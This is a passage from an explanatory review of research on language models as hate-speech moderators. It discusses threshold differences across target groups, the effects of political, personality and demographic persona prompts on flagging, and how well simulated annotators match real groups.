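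The models mostly agreed with people on which comments were more hateful. When Sachdeva and Boudol estimated the hatefulness of 5,990 comments from the models' answers alone, the ranking correlated at 0.92 with the one from human answers. The models and people disagreed more about the threshold for applying a label. This difference varied by question, so a model can flag more comments than people do under one question and fewer under another. The models applied the overall label "hate speech" more readily than their general thresholds would predict, but were mostly more reluctant to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence or genocide. About 88 percent of both people and models said that one comment about violence against disabled people was violent, but 75 percent of people and only 11 percent of models called it genocidal.

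### Thresholds by target group and by question order

Sachdeva and Boudol tested whether the thresholds depend on the target group, using the 5,990 comments, each with at least four annotators who mostly agreed on the target. For each combination of model and group, they added a term β that raises or lowers the model's threshold for comments about that group. Nine models and 14 groups give 126 terms, of which 82 were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 6 at the usual 5 percent level. However, with this many comments, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

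All nine models had lower thresholds for comments targeting Muslims than their general thresholds predicted, and most also did for comments targeting Jews. Thresholds were generally higher for comments targeting gay people, so it took more for the models to judge those comments hateful. For comments targeting Black people, the more capable models generally had higher thresholds and the less capable ones had lower ones. Llama and Grok had the most significant terms.

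The result for gay people can be consistent with Hartmann and colleagues' finding that the word "gay" raised hate scores, because the two studies tested different systems and made different comparisons. The swap test compared a sentence with the same sentence about a dominant group, while the Rasch study compared a model's rating with how human annotators would rate the same comment. A model could score a sentence higher because it mentions gay people and still rate an attack on them as less hateful than people do.

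If a model's threshold is too low for every group, the platform can correct it by raising the cut-off. Correcting a difference between groups would require a separate cut-off for each one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that such cut-offs can equalize error rates. To use them, however, the platform would first have to work out which group each post is about, and then defend applying different cut-offs to different groups.

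Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether the order of the questions affects the answers, which it should not. They reversed the questions, so that the one about genocide came first and the one about sentiment came near the end. Most models became less likely to choose the more hateful answers. The change was significant for Grok, MiniMax, GPT-OSS and Llama, the four models with the lowest capability scores. Their odds of choosing the more hateful answer fell by a factor of between 1.31 for MiniMax and 1.84 for GPT-OSS. If GPT-OSS had been equally likely to choose either of two answers in the original order, it would choose the more hateful one about 35 percent of the time in the reversed order. That shift is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-OSS and a rater with an α of 0.

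### Is a gap from human raters an error?

The Rasch study measures models against a scale set by human annotators, who may not have treated all groups alike. Suppose they underrated attacks on Muslims by 0.5 on the scale. A model that treated all groups alike would then appear to have a threshold 0.5 lower for Muslims. The result would be the same if the annotators rated all groups consistently and the model's threshold really were 0.5 lower for Muslims. All nine models differ from the annotators in the same direction, but that could be because the annotators' ratings were skewed or because the models share a tendency from similar training data and safety training.

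Earlier research on the same corpus found that human annotators rate comments differently when the target is a group they identify with. A panel with a different mix of people could therefore produce different values of θ, which would make the models appear to have different biases (a later section covers which annotators models agree with). The annotators also had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues described earlier, a short definition produced no more agreement than asking people for their personal opinions.

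Some thresholds are still worse than others. If a model changes its answer about the same comment when the questions are reversed, at least one of the two answers is wrong by any standard. When Hy4 misses an insult aimed at women but catches the same insult aimed at other groups, it breaks any rule that protects these groups equally, unless swapping the group changed the insult's meaning. When capable and less capable models depart from the human scale in opposite directions on comments about Black people, they can't all be applying the right standard, whatever it is.

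A general gap between a model's threshold and the median human's is weaker evidence of a fault. A platform for teenagers might want a moderator that flags more readily than most adults would, and a forum for political argument might want one that flags less readily. To call such a gap an error, an evaluator needs a written policy and a set of posts that people have labelled under it, with enough posts about each group to compare the groups. The Rasch model could then measure how far each moderator's threshold is from the policy's, rather than from that of the people who happened to annotate the corpus.

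## What changes when a model is given a political or personality persona?

A persona prompt can shift a model's threshold for flagging content even when the rule and the post stay the same. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave political personas to six open-weight models and had them look for hate speech in posts and memes. The personas barely changed most models' average accuracy, but they changed how much the models flagged. In a separate test, the larger models also more readily flagged attacks on their persona's own political side.

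### Choosing the personas

The personas come from PersonaHub, a collection of 200,000 short synthetic descriptions of people. Each model first took the Political Compass Test as each persona. Respondents rate 62 propositions from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and their answers place them on two scales, one from the economic left to the economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

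Together the scales make four corners, such as libertarian left and authoritarian right. For each model, the researchers picked 100 personas from each corner, favouring those far from the centre and close to the corner's diagonal. Three text models judged the same 10,000 posts under all 400 personas. The posts came from Hate-Identity, a dataset that records which group a hateful post targets. Three models that can read images judged 458 memes in the same way.

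A persona's political label describes how a model answered the test while playing that persona. Some of the persona descriptions are openly political, such as a local politician who values a pastor's endorsement (authoritarian right). Others are not, such as a sports fan who doesn't follow college basketball (libertarian left) and a department head who doubts that e-learning works (libertarian right).

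The moderation prompt explicitly instructs the model to adopt the persona, including its likely biases and sensitivity to hateful content, and to decide whether that person would consider the post hate speech. It mentions "specific guidelines" but doesn't include any. The experiment therefore tests how a model portrays someone's opinion, and personas might have less effect on a moderator with a detailed policy in its prompt.

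### How the errors cancel

Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 0.808 on the posts without a persona and an average of 0.813 across its personas. Accuracy changed by 0.013 or less for four of the other models, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on memes fell from 0.638 to 0.573. The personas, whatever their politics, mostly stopped this model from flagging memes. With a persona, it flagged only 3 to 6 percent of the memes and caught 5 to 9 percent of the hateful ones. The published figures imply that about 45 percent of the memes were hateful, so a model that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of about 0.55.

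Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy was 0.789 with authoritarian-right personas and 0.779 with libertarian-left ones. The published precision, recall and flag rates are enough to calculate approximate counts per 10,000 posts, of which about 2,180 were hateful.

| | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3,150 | 3,670 | +520 |
| True flags | 1,610 | 1,820 | +210 |
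| False flags | 1,540 | 1,850 | +310 |
| Misses | 570 | 360 | −210 |
| All errors | 2,110 | 2,210 | +100 |
| Miss rate | 26.2% | 16.5% | −9.7 points |
| False-alarm rate | 19.7% | 23.7% | +4.0 points |
| Accuracy | 78.9% | 77.9% | −1.0 point |

The libertarian-left personas flag 520 more posts, 210 of them correctly and 310 wrongly. Each extra correct flag removes an error and each extra wrong one adds an error, so the total number of errors rises by only 100.

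How well the errors cancel depends on how common hateful posts are, and with these error rates they would cancel exactly if about 29 percent of posts were hateful. If only 1 percent were, then in every 10,000 posts the libertarian-left personas would catch about 10 more hateful ones and wrongly flag about 400 more benign ones, lowering accuracy by almost 4 points. The false-alarm rates would probably be lower on an ordinary feed, as in earlier examples. Still, accuracy is a poor way to detect this kind of shift on a benchmark where a fifth to a third of the posts are hateful, because the errors largely cancel.

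Civelli and colleagues conclude that left-leaning personas flag more content than right-leaning ones. This is roughly right, since the libertarian-left personas flagged the most in five of the six models. But in Qwen2.5-32B, the authoritarian-left personas flagged the least, 28.2 percent of posts, compared with 29.1 percent for the authoritarian right. In all three text models, the gap between libertarian and authoritarian personas was at least as large as the gap between left and right.

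The choice of model can matter far more than the persona. Qwen2.5-VL-32B flagged between 45 and 53 percent of the memes, depending on the persona's political corner, while the 7-billion-parameter version never averaged more than 6 percent on the same memes.

### Agreement within and across ideologies

The researchers also compared the personas' verdicts in pairs. In Llama-3.1-70B, two personas from the same corner had an average kappa of 0.878, and two from different corners 0.840. That gap was 0.63 standard deviations, compared with 0.16 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The larger of the two Qwen vision models also had a wider gap than the smaller one, at 0.37 compared with 0.07. Civelli and colleagues infer that larger models separate ideologies more sharply, although two pairs of models are weak evidence for a general rule. All the gaps are statistically significant, but 400 personas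 make 79,800 overlapping pairs, enough to make even a trivial gap significant.

In the raw verdicts, an authoritarian-right persona and a libertarian-left persona of Llama-3.1-70B disagreed on 9.6 percent of posts. Two authoritarian-right personas disagreed on 6.9 percent, and two libertarian-left personas on 4.5 percent. More than half of the disagreement between the opposing personas would therefore be expected even if they shared the same politics.

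Personas with the same political position do not always agree most with one another. In Llama-3.1-70B, authoritarian-left personas agreed slightly more with libertarian-right personas (0.862) than with one another (0.851), and the same was true in Qwen2.5-32B.

Kappa is misleading for the small vision model. Its personas gave the same verdict at least 93 percent of the time, but their kappa was only about 0.4, which the researchers attribute to ambiguous memes or an unstable model. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which is high when nearly every meme goes unflagged. Gwet's AC1, a similar measure that is less sensitive to such imbalance, was 0.93.

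### Attacks on one's own side

For political hate speech, Civelli and colleagues selected personas separately for each model, taking the 200 furthest to the economic left and the 200 furthest to the right. These personas judged 688 Reddit posts attacking political groups, all of which the dataset labels as hateful. The table shows the percentage of posts that left and right personas flagged.

| Target of the post | Llama-3.1-8B, left / right | Qwen2.5-32B, left / right | Llama-3.1-70B, left / right |
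|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 66 / 48 | 54 / 37 | 70 / 51 |
| Communists | 65 / 43 | 51 / 39 | 69 / 55 |
| Democrats | 55 / 42 | 50 / 44 | 65 / 49 |
| Left-wingers | 61 / 42 | 48 / 35 | 61 / 41 |
| Right-wingers | 57 / 43 | 44 / 50 | 63 / 76 |
| Republicans | 51 / 41 | 45 / 51 | 56 / 68 |
| Conservatives | 56 / 42 | 43 / 51 | 54 / 62 |
| All posts | 60 / 43 | 49 / 40 | 63 / 51 |

In the smallest model, left-wing personas flag more content than right-wing ones regardless of the target, which seems to reflect a lower overall threshold for flagging. In the two larger models, right-wing personas flag more when the target is on the right. Llama-3.1-70B flags 76 percent of the attacks on right-wingers when given a right-wing persona and 63 percent when given a left-wing one.

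The totals in the bottom row mostly reflect attacks on the left, because the rates imply that fewer than a third of the posts attack the right. The totals therefore don't show a general difference between left and right personas. If attacks on each side counted equally, left personas of Llama-3.1-70B would flag about 62 percent and right personas about 59 percent.

Civelli and colleagues describe the pattern as personas defending their own side and downplaying hate against the other. Comparing left and right personas can't establish both claims without the model's verdicts when it has no persona, because the gap could come from left personas, right personas or both moving away from the default. In Llama-3.1-70B, left personas flag 63 percent of attacks on right-wingers and 61 percent of attacks on left-wingers, while right personas flag 76 and 41 percent. This doesn't necessarily mean that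 the right personas are the partisan ones, because the posts about each group are different and may not be equally hateful.

The test also has no benign posts, so it can't measure false alarms. Right-wing personas may be better at recognising hatred of the right, or they may have a lower threshold for flagging any criticism of it, in which case they would also flag legitimate criticism. On the general posts, where false alarms can be measured, the persona that flagged more posts added more false flags than true ones.

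In the University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026), Gianluca Demartini, who led the research, says that it shows an underlying risk that language models will lean towards certain perspectives when they identify harmful comments. The experiment supports something narrower. These models lean when the prompt tells them to adopt someone's biases, which doesn't reveal how they lean without such a prompt. If real partisans are quicker to see hatred in attacks on their own side, the larger models may even be portraying them well. (Whether a persona matches the people it stands for is the subject of the next section.)

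The effect may be a different size in ordinary use. The researchers chose the few hundred most extreme of 200,000 synthetic personas, so a typical persona would probably shift verdicts less. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may follow a persona more or less closely.

### Is the political compass a good guide?

In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested both the Political Compass and its connection to moderation, using eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and persona, they sampled 300 combinations of prompt features such as wording, answer format and option order, because the position measured from a single prompt can be misleading.

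The researchers reconstructed the test's scoring by submitting 372 sets of random answers to its website. A model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score 4.36 points towards the authoritarian end of a scale from −10 to 10. When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, such habits cancelled out and the model scored at the centre. The smallest Gemma model scored near the centre for a similar reason, as its individual answers leaned left or right no more consistently than chance.

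Civelli and colleagues used one fixed prompt to place each persona on the political compass. Some personas may therefore have landed in a corner because of how the model tends to answer questions in that role, and the same tendency could affect its yes-or-no verdicts on posts.

Authoritarian-left personas were the hardest to produce. Excluding the smallest model, 74 percent of their answers to economic propositions leaned left, as intended, but only 48 percent of their answers to social ones leaned authoritarian, no better than chance. Given this persona, Gemma 3 27B rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation. If the same happened with the older models, it could explain why their authoritarian-left personas didn't form a distinct group.

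A persona can move a model far on the political compass without changing its moderation much. Gemma 3 12B moved from −2.73 on the economic scale to +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and to −7.42 as a Marxist. The researchers then had the models judge 13,320 posts, also from Hate-Identity, half of them hateful and equally divided among ten target groups, and recorded the average probability of "hate" for each prompt. In every model, political personas accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in this average. The wording of the instruction accounted for 0.06 to 0.10 in seven of the eight models.

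Debevc and colleagues call the persona effects modest beside those of model size and target group. For target groups, they cite an average AUROC that ranged from 0.57 for posts about women to 0.69 for posts about LGBTQ+ people. But a persona that raised every probability without reordering the posts would leave AUROC unchanged, so the two effects are hard to compare. A standard deviation of 0.13 would also be large for a platform, because it means personas typically move the average probability by about 13 percentage points. By contrast, Llama-3.1-70B's flag rates across the four corners had a standard deviation of only about 0.02. Personas that state a political philosophy may have more effect than descriptions of a sports fan or a department head.

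In another task, the models judged whether the wording of 30 debate topics was positive or negative towards its subject, and personas made them less accurate. Compared with no persona, accuracy fell by 9 to 12 percentage points with left, right, libertarian or authoritarian personas, and by about 3 points with a centrist one. A fall of 10 points is only three topics, but nearly every model did worse with the ideological personas.

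### Personality types

Non-political personas can also change a model's verdicts. In *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) based their personas on the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI), which sorts people into 16 types by four either-or traits, such as thinking or feeling. They acknowledge that the test has limited scientific validity and treat the types as fictional characters.

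First, 293 people, mostly students and researchers, judged which of 20 tweets were hate speech. The original dataset labels ten of the tweets as hate speech and ten as merely offensive. People with the Myers-Briggs type ESFP flagged the most tweets as hate speech, 67.5 percent, and the next four types also had the feeling trait. But people with the type ESFJ, which also includes feeling and differs from ESFP by one letter, flagged less than half. Each type had only about 18 people on average, so a few strict or lenient people could produce such differences.

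The researchers then gave the official description of each type to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some personas changed the verdicts drastically. Qwen2.5-7B gave different verdicts as an ENFP and as an ESFP on 63 percent of 20,620 tweets, although the two types differ in only one trait. Its verdicts as an INTJ and as an ISTJ, which also differ in one trait, differed on only 8 percent of the tweets.

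The ESFP and ENFP personas disagreed on 63 percent of tweets because the model favoured "yes" for every tweet as an ESFP but didn't flag 63 percent of them as an ENFP. The dataset contained only hateful and offensive tweets, so the experiment doesn't show whether the ESFP persona would have flagged harmless ones too.

All four models gave "yes" a higher raw score with thinking personas than with feeling personas, the reverse of the main pattern in the human survey. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verdict depends on the gap between the "yes" and "no" scores, and a persona can raise both.

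Yuan and colleagues conclude that models exaggerate personality differences. That seems fair for Qwen2.5-7B, but the models are small, and each persona had only one prompt. Debevc and colleagues note that the study didn't repeat its questions with different wordings, so some of the variation may come from particular phrases in the descriptions rather than from the personalities.

### Do the reasons change with the verdict?

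If a persona changes which parts of a post a model responds to, the model's stated reasons should change along with its label. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 personas, each defined by one trait, such as being right-wing, aged 65 or somewhat lonely. Three models labelled 500 HateXplain posts as hate speech, offensive or normal, and listed the words that had led to each label. The table shows the percentage of posts given each label.

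| | GPT-OSS-120B | Mistral Medium | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing: hate / offensive / normal | 52 / 22 / 26 | 53 / 35 / 12 | 30 / 56 / 13 |
| Right-wing | 46 / 25 / 29 | 32 / 46 / 21 | 24 / 51 / 25 |
| Centrist | 47 / 28 / 25 | 24 / 57 / 18 | 16 / 63 / 21 |
| Gold labels | 25 / 15 / 60 | 25 / 15 / 60 | 25 / 15 / 60 |

Left-wing personas labeled more posts as hate speech than right-wing ones in all three models, as in most of the earlier results. The difference was 21 percentage points for Mistral and 6 for the other two. But every persona in the table was far stricter than the annotators, who labeled 60 percent of the posts normal. No political persona labeled more than 29 percent normal.

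This strictness helps explain why some personas appeared to improve Mistral's verdicts. Yang and colleagues scored normal, offensive and hate speech as three steps on a scale and measured how far each verdict was from the gold label. Mistral's average error was 0.72 steps without a persona and 0.55 with an atheist persona, and 11 of the 21 personas reduced the error by a statistically significant amount. The best personas were generally those that over-flagged less. Calling a normal post offensive instead of hateful halves the error on this scale, although the label is still wrong. Mistral's average macro F1, which gives no credit for near misses, was 45.6 percent without a persona and 45.9 percent with one. For Qwen3, 16 of the 21 personas increased the error by a statistically significant amount.

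Personas sometimes changed a model's cited words less than its labels, depending on the model and the trait. Krippendorff's alpha is another measure of agreement beyond chance, with a maximum of 1. Between Mistral's three political personas, it was 0.57 for the labels and 0.75 for the words, so these personas often cited the same evidence but reached different conclusions. Qwen3's political personas also agreed more on the words (0.66) than on the labels (0.52). GPT-OSS's political personas agreed less on the words (0.73) than on the labels (0.81), as did Mistral's personas for every other trait, such as age or religion. No persona significantly improved the match between a model's cited words and those that human annotators had highlighted, and some made it worse.

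One example is a post that marvels at white South Africans for looking corporate in their swimwear. GPT-OSS labelled it hate speech with the persona of a person with higher education, offensive with that of a left-winger or a person without formal education, and normal with that of a right-winger. It mentioned the word "white" in its reasoning each time. The gold label is hate speech, though many readers would probably call the post normal, as the model did with the right-wing persona.

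The model's reasoning about this post also shows how it builds a persona. When asked to answer as a left-winger, it reasons that such a person is probably sensitive to racism and stereotyping, then picks a label to fit. It switches to "I ain't never been to school much" when given the persona of someone without formal education. These explanations come from the model's assumptions about each kind of person, though they may sound like a different person's judgement.

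### Where would a real system use a persona?

None of these four studies examined a platform that gives its moderator a political or personality persona. Personas are most likely to be used for a simulated panel, in which one model labels each post several times as different people, so a researcher gets a distribution of labels without hiring annotators.

A panel of simulated personas can vary too little. Llama-3.1-70B's personas from opposite political corners had a kappa of about 0.80, while the people whom Röttger and colleagues asked for their personal opinions had a kappa of 0.20. The posts were different, but the gap is very large. Qwen2.5-7B's personality personas vary too much, because one of them flags everything. The spread of a simulated panel therefore depends heavily on the model and is not a reliable measure of the spread of human opinion.

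Using several models may add more variety than using several personas. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) gave four models personas based on two experts' doctoral theses, then had them label 825 utterances. Labels from one model with different personas agreed more than labels from different models with the same persona. The personas also didn't improve accuracy, and the researchers chose models from several providers for their main study. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025) notes that it is hard to separate a model's default perspective from its assigned persona.

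Personas might also seem useful for moderation that each user controls. But the systems that researchers have proposed for this ask for preferences instead of an identity:

- *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) learns thresholds for several kinds of content from an individual's own labels.
- *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* (2025) has users block or unblock kinds of content, which the model learns from examples in its prompt.
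- *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) describes DIY-MOD, a browser extension in which people say in their own words what upsets them, how much, and for how long they want the filter.

*Promptimizer* (2025) notes that people often start with only a vague idea of what they want to filter and struggle to write a rule, though they can usually judge examples. A few judged examples give more information about a user than a political label does. For instance, a left-wing user may want to see attacks on the left in order to answer them, but a left-wing persona would tend to hide them. A mistake in a personal filter affects only the user who set it up.

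A moderator for a whole platform has less use for a persona. If the platform wants to catch more hate speech, it can lower the threshold or rewrite the policy, and people can inspect either change. A persona also changes the threshold, but by an amount that nobody chose and that may depend on whom the post attacks. If a sports fan persona can end up in the libertarian-left corner, a prompt that describes who the moderator is could also shift its verdicts by accident, though these studies didn't test ordinary job descriptions.

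## Can a model judge as a given demographic group would?

The persona studies above mostly tested whether a persona changes a model's verdicts, not whether the new verdicts match those of real people. This match matters most for demographic prompts, which describe a persona only by attributes such as age, gender, race or education. Researchers hope to use these prompts to simulate annotators who are costly to recruit, so that a platform could find out how older users or Black users would judge a post without hiring any of them.

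Recruiting enough annotators from some demographic groups is difficult. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) added ratings from non-binary Americans to a dataset of 120 online comments. They obtained about 15 ratings per comment, compared with the roughly 54 from women and 54 from men already in the dataset. Each further requirement, such as living in a particular place, shrinks the pool of eligible annotators.

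So far, models seem able to estimate a group's average judgment fairly well, partly because most groups largely agree. They are much worse at reproducing the differences between groups, which are the reason for naming a group in the prompt.

### Early results

Beck and colleagues tested demographic prompts with five attributes on seven datasets in *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, first posted in 2023. According to a summary in *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026), a single attribute could change a model's predictions, and a prompt with all five changed the most labels. These changes weren't necessarily improvements, and later studies found that demographic prompts sometimes made predictions better and sometimes made them worse.

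In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) found that persona attributes often explained less than 10 percent of the variance in people's labels in the datasets they examined. This is a reason to expect modest gains from personas. At 10 percent, the best possible prediction from the attributes alone would correlate with those labels at only about 0.32.

*Hate Personified* (2024) found that other information in a prompt can outweigh a persona's demographics. Some prompts gave the model both a demographic attribute and the persona's supposed verdict on the post. In FlanT5-XXL, an older model, saying that the persona saw no hate had more influence than the attribute. The datasets had no separate labels for each demographic group, so the researchers could measure whether the model's verdicts changed, but not whether they came closer to the group's own. They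 warned practitioners not to rely mindlessly on models as a substitute for demographic attributes.

### Whose judgments does a model match by default?

Occhipinti and colleagues had the separate labels this question requires. They tested 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on rating how polite an email is, how intimate a tweet is and how offensive a Reddit comment is. Their data contain 43,402 ratings of 7,210 texts by 971 people. They kept the groups with enough annotators, which were men and women, three racial groups (Asian, Black and White), three levels of education and eight age bands. They scored each model against each group's votes with the similarity score s described earlier.

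Twelve of the models are instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further to follow requests. The other 11 are base models, trained only to predict text. Most models came closest to White annotators and to those with a college degree when given no persona and averaged over the three tasks. The average gap in s between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-tuned ones. A gap of 0.047 corresponds to moving about 19 percent of the votes by one point on the scale. The gap between men and women was below 0.01. Schäfer and colleagues had found a similar pattern in two proprietary models, which were furthest from Black annotators and equally close to men and women.

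Some of the racial gap comes from how few annotators from a group rated each text. If only one Black annotator rated a text, the distribution for that group is a single vote, which is harder to match than several votes spread over the scale. When the researchers kept one randomly chosen vote per group for each text, most of the gaps in the base models shrank substantially and a few reversed. The racial gaps also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but every one of those models still matched White annotators more closely. The evidence that this default exists is therefore stronger than the evidence for its size.

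It is also weaker on the task closest to content moderation. For offensiveness, the average White–Black gap in the instruction-tuned models was only 0.023, and 3 of the 12 models didn't show it. The education result reversed, with 9 of the 12 models closest to people with a high school education or less. The common description of models as White and college-educated by default is therefore based on an average over three tasks, and the college-educated part is wrong for offensive comments.

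Differences between the texts each group rated could produce a similar gap. Suppose a model matches every group on 90 percent of clear comments and 60 percent of difficult ones. If 80 percent of the comments one group rated were clear, the model would match that group 84 percent of the time. If only half of the comments another group rated were clear, the figure would be 75 percent, although the model treats both groups alike. Kamruzzaman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Alipour and colleagues, which found that text difficulty and individual annotators' sensitivity explained more of the variation in offensiveness ratings than demographics did.

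Occhipinti and colleagues' data has about six ratings per text, so the groups can't all have rated the same texts. This could affect their comparison of how closely models match each group by default. It doesn't affect their main experiment, which compares the same model's predictions for the same text and group with and without a demographic prompt.

### What happens when the prompt names the group

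Averaged over all groups and tasks, the prompts barely changed how well the instruction-tuned models matched the named groups. Five models improved, two stayed the same and five got worse. But the match improved for White annotators, men, and people with a college degree or a high school education, and worsened for Black and Asian annotators, women, and people with a graduate degree.

The largest losses were on offensiveness. Asking a model to answer as a Black annotator lowered s for Black annotators by 0.074. The loss was 0.035 each for Asian annotators and women, and 0.087 for Black women. A researcher trying to represent Black annotators would have done better to leave race out of the prompt.

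Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than the average annotator did, by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1. The prompt raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.080, which was the right direction but 0.028 too far. This overshoot doesn't explain the loss by itself, because a model that started at the overall human average would still have ended closer to Black annotators' average, 0.028 away instead of 0.052.

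The match got worse because these models generally overrated the comments' offensiveness even before the prompt named a group. An upward shift of 0.080 can lower s by at most 0.080, and s fell by 0.074, so nearly all of the shift moved the models' ratings further from Black annotators' ratings. Across models and profiles, the more a prompt raised the offensiveness ratings, the more the match worsened (r = −0.93).

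For politeness, the same mechanism improved the models' match with people. Without a persona, the models' average politeness rating was 0.38, while people's was 0.58. The persona prompts tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to people's, but only 5 of 11 profiles moved the models in the same direction as the group's difference from the average. For example, Asian annotators rated the emails as less polite than average, by 0.027, but the prompt naming them raised the instruction-tuned models' ratings by 0.029.

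Subtracting one profile's shift from another's removes any effect common to both. The published shifts for offensiveness give these differences in average rating.

| | Human annotators | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Asian minus White | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |

The instruction-tuned models exaggerate the difference between Black and White annotators by about half. They also produce a difference between women and men that barely exists in the human ratings. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts activate a stereotype of who takes offence, and the gender result is good evidence for this. The race result is more favourable to the prompts than the 0.074 makes it look. If a researcher first corrected a model's general tendency to overrate offensiveness,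 naming Black annotators in the prompt might bring its ratings closer to theirs, but the study did not test this.

The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In a second version, the model stated its own attributes in a short interview before rating the text. The loss for Black annotators grew slightly, and the effect on the instruction-tuned models became negative for all sixteen groups. This means the harm to minority groups persisted and majority groups no longer benefited.

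### Does instruction-tuning cause the problem?

Eleven of the models come in both a base and an instruction-tuned version, so Occhipinti and colleagues could compare versions with the same pretraining. Demographic prompts improved the match in 10 of the 11 base models and, on average, for every group. This suggests that instruction tuning contributes to the uneven effect.

Base models spread their probabilities widely over the scale, which can inflate s. But the average gain from the prompts was 0.032 when the researchers looked only at each model's most likely answer, compared with 0.014 otherwise, so the gain doesn't come from the spread alone.

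Part of it does come from the general level of the ratings. The base models also overrated offensiveness, and most profiles lowered their ratings. The Black profile raised them by only 0.005, a tenth of Black annotators' real difference from the average. But the base models reproduced the difference between Black and White annotators almost exactly (see the table above), and later training seems to have enlarged that difference in the models' ratings.

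Amin and colleagues found a related effect when they asked models what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. Gemma 3 12B's average error, with overestimates and underestimates cancelling out, grew from 0.9 percentage points before post-training to 9.8 after it. Ministral 3 14B's grew from 1.7 to 9.2 points. Safety training could cause this shift by making models more cautious about toxic language.

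Neither study identifies which part of the later training is responsible. Companies combine several kinds of training at this stage, and Occhipinti and colleagues also had to prompt base models in plain text and the other models in a chat format. Going back to base models isn't an attractive remedy, because without a persona the instruction-tuned versions scored 0.077 higher on s, far more than the base models gained on average from the prompts. Larger models generally matched annotators better, but size had almost no correlation with whether a demographic prompt helped (r = 0.016).

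### How much of a person should the prompt describe?

A prompt with only one attribute leaves out most of what might shape someone's judgment, so adding more detail might help. Kamruzzaman and colleagues tested this by prompting five models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, with every possible combination of the attributes in five datasets. They measured agreement with human labels using a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

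Demographic prompts helped most broadly on toxicity, where four of the five models did better with one to three attributes than with none. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.276 without attributes to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. The prompt with all eight attributes was never the best, and for most models it was significantly worse. On politeness, four of the five models did best without any attributes. On offensiveness, race was the only attribute that helped, and only in some models. For example, it raised Qwen's kappa from 0.205 to 0.256.

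The evidence for a peak at one to three attributes is weaker than the evidence that full profiles do harm, because the researchers plot the best combination they found for each number of attributes. With eight attributes there are 28 pairs and 56 sets of three, but only one full set. Suppose the attributes made no real difference and each kappa varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 28 pairs would still beat the average by about 0.04, nearly as much as Mistral's gain. An operator who wants to use a short profile should choose it on one set of posts and test it on another.

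The finding that naming race can help on offensiveness seems to contradict Occhipinti and colleagues, who used comments from the same dataset, POPQUORN, but both can be right. Kamruzzaman and colleagues report one agreement score for all annotators, and they note that several of their datasets have mostly White annotators. The overall score can rise if naming race improves the match with the White majority, even if it worsens the match with Black annotators. The two studies also used different models.

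Kamruzzaman and colleagues tried to predict which attributes would help in a persona prompt. Across 25 comparisons, an attribute's influence on human labels never predicted its usefulness in a prompt. They propose that an attribute helps when its subgroups associate the same words with toxicity or offensiveness, and fails when the subgroups disagree, because no single persona prompt can fit both. But a persona prompt names only one subgroup, so it doesn't have to fit the other. Naming the group also ought to help most when groups react to different words. The evidence is thin too, with some correlations resting on only five attributes. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* reports more simply that models use only some of the attributes in a profile.

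Richer descriptions can also make simulated groups too similar. Piot and Parapar (2026), in *From Self to Other*, gave Llama 3.1 8B three descriptions of a man or a woman and measured how much the two personas agreed on hate speech. Their kappa was 0.26 when the description gave only the gender, 0.58 when it included a sentence about lived experience and cultural background, and 0.94 when it was a longer biography. The kappa between the majority votes of real men and women was 0.65. Both biographies described someone who had often met language meant to demean people like them, which probably explains why the personas converged. A researcher could therefore make simulated men and women agree only slightly or almost completely by changing the description.

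*Algorithmic Fairness in NLP* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about detailed profiles. It used Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini to compare short persona prompts with profiles enriched by retrieved background material. Some personas belonged to the group that a post attacked and others did not. The paper concludes that adding demographic attributes can reduce bias in hate speech detection, though with limitations. However, the goal was fairer detection across target groups, which doesn't require simulating any group's judgments accurately. A persona could even out a model's error rates by changing the model's threshold for flagging posts about certain groups, without making it judge posts as any real group would.

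### Do simulated groups disagree as real ones do?

Piot and Parapar also tested three small models on five pairs of groups: men and women, White and Black people, Christians and atheists, liberals and conservatives, and straight and gay people. The human labels came from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which the Rasch study of thresholds also used. Piot and Parapar took the majority vote within each group and measured how well the two groups in each pair agreed. With all "unsure" answers removed, kappa ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, so the paired groups agreed on most comments.

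Mistral's Nemo came closest to these figures. The kappa between its male and female personas was 0.68, close to the 0.65 between real men and women. Its kappas for the other pairs were also close to the human ones, except for liberals and conservatives. Piot and Parapar suggest that Nemo may be the best-calibrated choice for preserving differences between groups.

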